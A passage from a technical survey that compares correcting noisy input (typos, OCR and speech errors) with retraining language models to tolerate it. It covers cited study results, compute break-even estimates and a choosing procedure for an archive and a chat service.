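Losing ten points on clean text is hard to justify unless somebody is choosing typos to fool the model. The recogniser lost eight points on clean text, compared with two in its original test on film reviews, which suggests that errors do unusually little harm in sentiment classification. A review remains positive when a few of its words are missing, but a question may become unanswerable.

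### Grammar and spelling correctors

Modern correctors can rewrite a whole sentence, much as a translation system does, so they can change word order and word endings. But the main model can't start until the corrector has generated the sentence, and the new sentence may not mean what the writer intended.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* describes such a test with KoGEC, a Korean corrector built from pretrained translation models. The researchers introduced five kinds of typo into 5% to 25% of the syllables in exam questions, ran the questions through KoGEC, and gave its output to four language models. Of the 20 combinations of model and typo, correction raised accuracy in four, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in 15. Most changes were under one point, and the largest drop was 2.2 points.

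The corrector's outputs help explain this. KoGEC repaired words in which a stray letter stood outside its syllable, but it missed some typos that produced another valid Korean syllable, as typos often do. It turned one badly damaged question about accounting information into a fluent question about information, dropping the word "accounting". KoGEC hardly changed the scores on clean exam questions, but on mathematics problems it produced empty or endlessly repeating text even when the question had no typos. Teams should therefore test a corrector on the kind of text they handle, including text without errors.

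### Asking the model to repair the text first

A language model can correct its own input if prompted to do so. The simplest way is to warn it that the question may contain typos. In the Korean study, this warning changed exam scores by at most about a point in either direction. On clean mathematics problems, a similar warning cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 34% to 18%.

Mu and colleagues repair questions in a separate step. They show GPT-4o pairs of damaged and clean questions and ask it to write an instruction for turning the damaged version into the clean one. For scrambled letters, the instruction begins "Correct the spelling errors and improve the readability of the text". A language model follows this instruction to rewrite each question. GPT-4o also uses corrected questions and their answers to write a second instruction, which guides the model when it answers.

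The researchers then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The table shows GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score on three sets of mathematics problems, which was 81.8% on clean text.

| Method | Changed letters | Sound-alike words |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| Correct and answer in one prompt | 68.7% | 69.7% |
| Guide the answer only | 71.9% | 70.5% |
| Correct first, then answer | 76.5% | 73.2% |
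| Correct first, then guide the answer | 77.4% | 76.6% |

Correcting the text in a separate step produced most of the gain for changed letters and more than half of it for sound-alike words, such as "bee" for "be". Asking for a correction and an answer in one prompt did worse than no correction on four of the six tests.

These gains may be overestimates. GPT-4o created both the errors and the instructions for repairing them. The paper also mentions it as a model that could do the rewriting, and if it did, a stronger model than GPT-3.5 Turbo read the questions first. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the instructions still helped on average, but it slightly lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when letters had changed.

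Stronger models had less to gain from correction. On one set of only 254 problems, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o3-mini averaged 82.8% on clean text and 81.5% when letters were changed. Correction and guidance brought the average back to 82.8%, a gain of about three questions per model. All three models are now old, and the study doesn't show whether a current model would gain anything.

According to the paper, the full method uses 1.7 to 3 times as many tokens as plain prompting. That includes writing the two instructions, which a team does only once. Based on the paper's token counts, each question with changed letters then takes about 795 tokens, 27% more than the 628 for plain prompting. The delay comes mainly from rewriting the question, which took about 85 tokens. At 100 tokens per second, that would add almost a second to the user's wait.

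### A separate language model as corrector

A team can also use one model to correct the input and another to answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested this on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*. They trained small language models to imitate speech-recognition errors and people's grammatical mistakes, and used rules to insert scanning errors and typos. Error rates ranged from about 5% to 35% of words.

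One of three models corrected the questions before Mistral-7B answered them. The table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy for each kind of noise, averaged over the four error rates.

| Errors in the question | Not corrected | Corrected by GPT-3.5 | Corrected by Mistral-7B | Corrected by Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 50.8% | 46.6% | 45.1% |
| Speech recognition | 46.1% | 49.0% | 47.6% | 44.6% |
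| Scanning | 45.8% | 48.4% | 47.2% | 44.7% |
| Grammar | 48.0% | 49.9% | 48.4% | 44.4% |
| Typing | 45.6% | 49.6% | 47.2% | 44.2% |

Correcting questions with GPT-3.5 recovered most of the accuracy lost to typos without lowering accuracy on clean ones. Correcting them with Llama 2 lowered accuracy for every kind of error. Given a question about moving a factory from the United States to Brazil, Llama 2 returned only the statement that the factory had moved and left out the question.

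Self-correction gained Mistral 1.6 points on questions with typos but lost it 3.8 on clean ones, so it helps overall only if more than 70% of messages contain typos. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 examine 500 messages people sent to a chatbot. A little over 40% contained typos, grammatical mistakes or irrelevant material, so on this evidence Mistral's self-correction would have done more harm than good.

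The researchers hoped that a small model could correct the instructions at lower cost. They fine-tuned one with 1.1 billion parameters on synthetic errors, but it misinterpreted the instructions and could not correct them accurately. The language models in this study are several generations old, and newer small models may do better. However, training a model to restore text does not guarantee that it will correct prompts well. LLaDA was trained to restore masked text, but it usually lowered its own accuracy when Yadav and colleagues used it to repair prompts.

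### Making fewer unnecessary changes

Since overcorrection harms clean text, a corrector should make as few changes as possible. *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (2026) collected the words that people associate with other words and corrected their spelling with a language model, using a prompt with instructions to change as little as possible and return only the corrected response. Under these instructions, the model must keep any response that is correct German, a correctly spelled name, or a correct foreign word that isn't a typical German misspelling.

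The researchers used 1,000 trials with misspelled responses that people had corrected. They developed the prompt on half of the trials and used the other half to measure how well the model's corrections matched the human ones. A team could test its own prompt the same way, but it would also need plenty of correct messages, because a sample of misspelled ones will understate how often the corrector spoils good text.

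A system can also detect damaged messages first and correct only those. In the Korean study, a simple classifier used one of the language model's internal vectors to predict whether a question contained typos. Given a random question with typos and a random clean one, it gave the one with typos the higher score about 90% to 94% of the time, even for a kind of typo missing from its training data. The researchers used the classifier to choose which questions to answer with step-by-step reasoning, but it could also be used to choose which ones to correct. This method requires access to the model's internal values, which commercial providers don't usually give.

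Reasoning raised the Korean model A.X-Light's score on questions with mistyped letters from 46.2% to 52.5%, but it raised the score on clean questions even more, from 49.5% to 57.1%, so the improvement did not come from greater tolerance of typos. When the model reasoned only about suspicious questions, it scored 49.8% on the mistyped ones and produced about half as much text as when it reasoned about every question.

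Some misspellings have more than one plausible correction, and the best response may be to ask the user which one they meant. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on an Arabic-focused language model, describes 10,000 training prompts of this kind, chosen because silently correcting the word can change the request. Each prompt comes with the intended correction, the alternatives, and a label for whether the assistant should ask the user to clarify. The developers left the set out of the final fine-tuning because the model no longer showed the weakness it targeted. A separate corrector usually can't ask the user. If it passes on only one reading, the main model can't ask either, because its input no longer contains the ambiguity.

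### Speech transcripts and new kinds of noise

A corrector has more information when text comes from speech recognition than when it is typed. A recogniser usually considers several transcripts and outputs the most probable one, but the right word may be in another. In generative error correction, a language model receives all of these transcripts and writes a single transcript from them.

In *Denoising GER*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared this text-only method with their own, which also gives the language model information from the recording. For training, they mixed background sounds into 100 hours of people reading books aloud. They tested the correctors on recordings with sounds from the same collection, sounds from a different collection, or no added sounds. The table gives word error rates.

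| Test recordings | No correction | Text-only correction | Text and audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sounds, easier speech | 7.61% | 6.32% | 5.82% |
| Same sounds, harder speech | 11.85% | 8.87% | 8.24% |
| Different sounds, easier speech | 6.65% | 6.42% | 6.18% |
| Different sounds, harder speech | 10.82% | 10.27% | 8.16% |
| No added sounds, easier speech | 2.72% | 2.53% | 2.08% |
| No added sounds, harder speech | 5.66% | 5.18% | 4.32% |

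Text-only correction removed 17% to 25% of the errors with familiar background sounds but only 3% to 5% with unfamiliar ones, probably because different sounds cause different recognition errors. Using audio helped most with harder speech and unfamiliar sounds, where it removed about a quarter of the errors. Audio can also settle cases that text alone can't, such as whether a speaker said "did" or "didn't". However, Liu and colleagues' method goes beyond input correction because it also trains a small network to clean up the sound before recognition.

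A learned corrector thus has the same weakness as a model trained to tolerate errors, because what it learns about one kind of noise carries over only partly to another. The Uzbek corrector trained on the wrong visual errors even made real scans worse. The methods differ in what a team must do when the noise changes:

| Method | Work needed for a new kind of noise |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Edit the rules |
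| Dictionary checker | Add words, or change which edits it considers |
| Word recogniser, grammar corrector or transcript corrector | Retrain the corrector |
| Shared codes | Build new codes and fine-tune every model that uses them |
| Repair prompt | Edit the instruction |

Retraining a corrector usually takes less computation than retraining the main model. The word recogniser has about a million parameters, and Liu and colleagues' method trains 26 million while leaving a seven-billion-parameter language model frozen. One corrector can also serve several models and stay in place when a team replaces them. But it may need retraining for a new subject, even if the typos stay the same. Pruthi and colleagues retrained their recogniser when they moved from film reviews to the paraphrase task, because it can restore only words in its vocabulary.

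## Choosing between retraining and input correction

Retraining and correction both need new work when the noise changes, so the choice depends on which gives better answers and what each costs to run. Few researchers have tried both on the same data, and the fullest comparison dates from 2021.

### Both routes on the same text

Náplava and colleagues tested two remedies on systems trained on clean text for translation, grammatical tagging and finding names. In the first, they retrained each system on a mixture of clean text and text with synthetic errors, without increasing the number of training steps. In the second, they left each system unchanged and ran its input through a separate grammar and spelling corrector. The table gives BLEU scores for the 2,223 Czech sentences from the translation website, both as people typed them and after hand correction.

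| System | As typed | Corrected by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean text | 43.3 | 50.9 |
| Trained on clean and noisy text | 47.0 | 50.5 |
| Trained on clean text, with a corrector in front | 44.1 | 50.4 |

Errors lowered the score by 7.6 BLEU points. Noisy training recovered about half of that loss, and the corrector recovered about a tenth. Each lowered the score on clean text by about half a point. If gains and losses in BLEU add up, noisy training raises the overall score when at least 10% of sentences contain errors, while the corrector raises it only when about 38% do.

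On tagging and name-finding, correcting the input worked better than retraining, even though the test errors came from the same program as the retrained systems' training errors, which should have favoured retraining. Náplava and colleagues had expected correction to do better because these tasks have little training data. A system can make only a few passes over a small dataset before it starts to memorise it, and in that time it would have to learn both the task and the errors. A corrector has already learned about errors from other text. The translation system had enough data and capacity to learn both, and it avoided the false alarms that a separate corrector raises.

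Retraining and input correction each outperformed the unmodified system only when the share of edited words passed a threshold, which varied by task but was at most about 5%. Native-speaking students made errors at about that rate in their essays, so even with the systems of 2021 it was reasonable to leave both the model and the input unchanged for careful writers' text. The threshold is probably higher now, because current models lose less accuracy to the same errors and correctors can still miscorrect names.

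Agrawal and colleagues compared retraining with input correction on Llama 3 8B and the smaller Flan-T5, using three classification tasks. They used a program to search for the changes to the instructions that lowered accuracy most. For retraining, they added LoRA modules that moved a damaged instruction's internal vector towards that of the clean one. For input correction, they had the model rewrite the instruction before following it. The table shows the relative degradation that remained after each method.

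| Method | Replaced words | Changed letters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | 7.7% |
| Trained to align the vectors | 11.3% | 5.3% |
| Corrected once | 13.0% | 1.6% |
| Corrected up to five times | 12.5% | 1.5% |
| Corrected up to five times by a fine-tuned model | 7.2% | 3.0% |

For changed letters, one round of correction removed about four fifths of the harm, while alignment training removed less than a third. For replaced words, alignment did slightly better than correction by a model with no special training. The set-up suits correction unusually well, because a team needs to correct a fixed instruction only once, whereas it would have to correct each new user message.

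Both models are old, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison on a leading model of 2026.

### Pretraining against a spell-checker

The closest comparison of reconstruction pretraining with correction comes from search engines. A dense retriever turns the query and every passage into vectors, then returns the passages whose vectors best match the query's. Queries are short (they averaged about four words in one company's logs), so a single typo can damage a quarter of the text. *Typos-aware Bottlenecked Pre-Training for Robust Dense Retrieval* (Zhuang, Shou and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect with a score that rises as the first relevant passage gets closer to the top of the results. One typo per query cut a BERT-based retriever's score from 32.5 to 14.1. Fine-tuning on misspelled queries raised it to 22.6, and a version that builds its word vectors from letters reached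 26.2.

According to Zhuang and colleagues, retrievers fine-tuned in this way still did worse on misspelled queries than systems with a good separate spell-checker. They therefore added typos to the pretraining:

1. A program masks some words of a passage and misspells others.
2. A BERT encoder compresses the damaged passage into a single vector.
3. A small decoder receives that vector and the original passage, with every masked or misspelled word hidden.
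4. The decoder predicts the hidden words in their correct spelling.

The decoder has only two layers, too few to predict the words well from context, so the encoder has to store information about them in its vector. Unlike BART's objective, this one trains the model to output "doctor" when the input contains "doctro". After pretraining, the researchers discarded the decoder and fine-tuned the encoder for search, again with misspelled queries.

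The new pretraining narrowed the gap with the spell-checker systems and did not harm results on correctly spelled queries. When the researchers removed parts of the method, they found the pretraining was crucial to its best results on typos. The pretraining still needed an objective designed for misspellings. So did the phonetic pretraining that helped ByT5 more than two spelling correctors did. No study appears to have compared a corrector with plain BART-style pretraining, which adds no misspellings or sounds.

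### Which corrector to use on scanned text

Most studies of scanned text compare one corrector with another, because archives want readable, searchable text. BART, which is pretrained to reconstruct corrupted text, can itself serve as the corrector. Thomas, Gaizauskas and Lu (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for Post-OCR Correction of Historical Newspapers*, fine-tuned BART and Llama 2 to correct nineteenth-century newspapers. BART lowered the character error rate by 23.3%, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 lowered it by 54.5%. Thomas (2024) separately reports a 43.3% reduction for the seven-billion-parameter version. Size explains part of the difference, since even the smaller Llama 2 has more than 15 times as many parameters as the largest BART, but the results give no reason to prefer a model just because it was pretrained on reconstruction.

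Small correctors are still useful when there is no hand-corrected text to train on. Guan and Greene (2024), in *Advancing Post-OCR Correction*, trained models including mBART, mT5 and ByT5 on synthetic errors alone. The models reduced character errors by 12% to 48% across eight languages, including Irish and Telugu. The test pages were computer-generated images that had been artificially degraded, so results on real scans may differ.

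*ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent comparison. Four teams corrected OCR text from newspapers and books in English, French and German without seeing the page images. The table shows the best complete entry of each team that covered every test set. The last column is the percentage of passages that improved minus the percentage that got worse.

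| Corrector | Preparation | Character errors left | Net passages improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.26% | 0 |
| Mistral Small 3 (24 billion parameters) | Continued pretraining, fine-tuning, checks on the output | 0.50% | 90 |
| DeepSeek for English, Gemma 3 for French and German | Prompt only | 1.06% | 70 |
| Qwen3 (14 billion parameters) | Fine-tuning | 1.76% | 36 |

The winning team continued Mistral's pretraining on about 80 billion tokens of historical documents. By the usual rule of thumb, that takes 1.2 × 10²² operations, more than twice as many as all of BART's pretraining. The prompt-only entry needed no training and removed over half the errors, more than the fine-tuned Qwen3 did.

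A fourth team used the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 with only a prompt. On French text, it improved far more passages than it harmed (a net score of about 60), yet the overall error rate rose from 1.76% to 1.85%. A few bad rewrites can outweigh many small repairs, so a team should check both the net score and the error rate. Correction has less to offer on pages that are already clean. On the cleanest German books, the best entry lowered the error rate from 0.40% to 0.29%.

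Other studies also found that the choice of corrector matters a lot. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7 Max gave the largest and most consistent improvements on old newspapers. Qwen3 32B often made the text worse by adding text of its own, in one case raising the character error rate from 3.66% to 4.80%. *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* (2025) found useful gains for English but not for Finnish. In *Revise* (2026), correcting scanned documents made them easier for a search system to find, but some correctors trained on a single kind of error did worse than no correction because they changed too much.

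*Rewrite, Then Veto* (Fonseca Cacho, 2026) describes a way to limit such damage that takes little compute. A large model rewrites the passage, a program lists every change, and a small model (0.6 billion parameters) selects which to keep. Rejected changes revert to the scanned text. On the competition's test sets, this lowered the error rate of all five correctors tested by 0.26 to 0.44 percentage points, but it raised the winning entry's error rate from 0.50% to 0.65%. The filter helps when a corrector changes too much, but it can reject correct changes from a corrector that makes few unnecessary ones.

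Having a model replace only the errors in a text can make the text worse, even when the model is told exactly where every error is. When Fonseca Cacho tested this with an eight-billion-parameter model, the error rate rose from 2.75% to 5.62%. The same model did better when it rewrote the whole passage and a program then discarded any changes outside the marked places.

### When retraining becomes cheaper

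Retraining takes a lot of computation once and adds nothing to the cost of each message. A corrector takes a little computation every time. The two use the same amount after

N = R / c

messages, where R is the number of operations for retraining and c is the number for correcting one message.

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token. Take a corrector with 200 million parameters, half in its encoder and half in its decoder, and a message of 100 tokens. The message goes through the encoder and the corrected version through the decoder, so

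c = 2 × (2 × 10⁸) × 100 = 4 × 10¹⁰ operations.

An eight-billion-parameter language model needs 3.2 × 10¹² floating-point operations to read 100 tokens and write 100, not counting its instructions. That is 80 times as many as the other corrector needs. The table gives the break-even points for both.

| Retraining | Operations | Break-even with the small corrector | Break-even with the language model |
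|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more pretraining for BART | 5 × 10²⁰ | 12.5 billion messages | 160 million |
| Fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 120 million | 1.5 million |
| Continued pretraining of that model on 157 billion tokens | 7.5 × 10²¹ | 190 billion | 2.3 billion |

Choosing by these figures makes sense only if both routes work equally well. In the Czech translation test, the corrector scored lower than retraining, and no saving in computation would make up for that.

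The computing often costs very little. At $3 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, the fine-tuning in the second row costs about $10, and so does correcting 120 million messages with the small corrector. A week of an engineer's time at $100 an hour costs $4,000, as much as correcting 48 billion messages. An extra week of building and testing will therefore usually matter more than the computing bill.

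A live corrector will cost more than this. It has to respond immediately, so it can't process messages in large batches, and generating text one token at a time leaves most of a GPU idle. If the GPU runs at 1% of peak speed instead of 40%, each correction costs 40 times as much, and the break-even point against fine-tuning falls from 120 million messages to three million. Correcting a 100-token message at 500 tokens per second also makes the user wait a fifth of a second, a delay that retraining avoids.

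Changing noise and multiple models favour correction. Suppose a team has M models, the noise changes K times, and adapting the corrector takes T operations each time. The break-even point is then

N = K(M × R − T) / c.

With three eight-billion-parameter models and four changes a year, the team would fine-tune 12 times. This raises the break-even point to about 1.4 billion messages a year, even after counting the roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations needed to train the small corrector on the same 100 million tokens. Retraining also takes more staff time, because each of the 12 retrained models needs its own tests. The team must also test the corrector with each model, but it can find many of the corrector's mistakes by reading the output.

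### A procedure for choosing

1. Measure how much accuracy the errors in a sample of real messages cost the model. A perfect corrector would recover about that much. If the loss is too small to matter, do nothing, and repeat the test when the model or the users change.
2. Find out whether the team can change the model's weights. If not, it can correct the input or switch to another model. Switching deserves a test, since Ganesh and colleagues found that typos harm some models far more than others.
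3. Estimate how often the noise will change. Retraining suits errors that stay the same for years. If they change every few months, a prompt or a word list is easier to update.
4. Calculate the break-even point in money, including staff time, and check whether users will accept the delay.
5. Estimate the cost of a wrong correction. If a corrector repairs 50 messages in every thousand and spoils five, it is worth using only if a spoiled message does less than ten times the harm of an unrepaired one. Where it does more, have the corrector flag doubtful words for a person to check.
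6. Decide whether anyone will need the original wording. Retraining leaves the text alone. With correction, store the original and keep the corrected version beside it.
7. If the better route still leaves too large a loss, try both. Run the noisy training examples through the corrector before training the model on them, so that the model learns to handle the errors the corrector leaves behind and the ones it introduces. Náplava and colleagues give no score for the two together, so a team would have to measure whether the second route adds anything.

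### A newspaper archive

A library might have a million newspaper pages, scanned twenty years ago, that historians search and quote. The errors won't change, since nobody is adding pages. The library can correct each page once and use the result for every later search, so the cost of correction doesn't depend on the number of searches, and the time it takes doesn't matter.

Correcting the text is the better choice here. Retraining a search model might help people find pages, but they would still have to read the errors. At 5,000 tokens a page, a 24-billion-parameter model would need about 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations to read and rewrite the whole archive, which would cost about $1,000 at 40% of peak speed or $10,000 at a tenth of that speed. Repeating the competition winner's continued pretraining would cost at least $24,000 on the same optimistic assumption of 40%, plus the work of assembling 80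 billion tokens of old text. Most libraries could reasonably skip this step. Without it, Fonseca Cacho fine-tuned public models and pooled their edits to get down to 0.69% errors, compared with the winner's 0.50%.

The main danger is a wrong correction. Ehrmann and colleagues point out that a model which modernises old words or adds plausible ones alters a historical source. The library should therefore keep the scanned text and the page image, label the corrected text as machine-made, and search both versions. It should also test the corrector separately on its cleanest pages, and leave those pages uncorrected if the corrector doesn't improve them. The competition's scores are only a partial guide, because they ignore capitals and punctuation. A historian who studies spelling or punctuation should work from the page image.

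For a small collection, the library could also scan the pages again with newer software. Ehrmann and colleagues consider this impractical for millions of pages.

### A public chat service

A chat service receives typos from many kinds of writers, in many languages and on many subjects, and the mix keeps changing. Users expect a quick reply and can rephrase a question if the answer is wrong.

For most messages, the service should start by neither retraining the model nor correcting the input. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, typos in 10% of words lowered the scores of the largest open models by only a few percent on average, but the effect depended heavily on the language. The Gemma models' average score across tasks rose from 56.4 to 57.5 in English but fell from 57.3 to 50.5 in Russian. A service with many Russian users should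 therefore measure the loss in Russian separately and test any corrector on Russian text, since one that works in English may not work in Russian.

If the service controls the model's weights and finds a loss worth fixing, it can add noisy examples to its next planned round of fine-tuning. At ten million messages a day, it would reach the break-even point of 120 million messages in 12 days. The gain may be small, as it was on knowledge questions when Alajrami and colleagues fine-tuned models on noisy instructions. If the service rents a model and can't fine-tune it, it can still correct messages in the languages where a test shows a gain.

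Correcting every message would break some requests. A user who pastes in a job application and asks for a list of its spelling mistakes needs those mistakes left in, and a programmer may need help with a misspelled variable name. A safer design sends the model the original message with any suggested corrections, so the model can ignore a bad correction. The service should also ask users to confirm doses, dates and sums of money.
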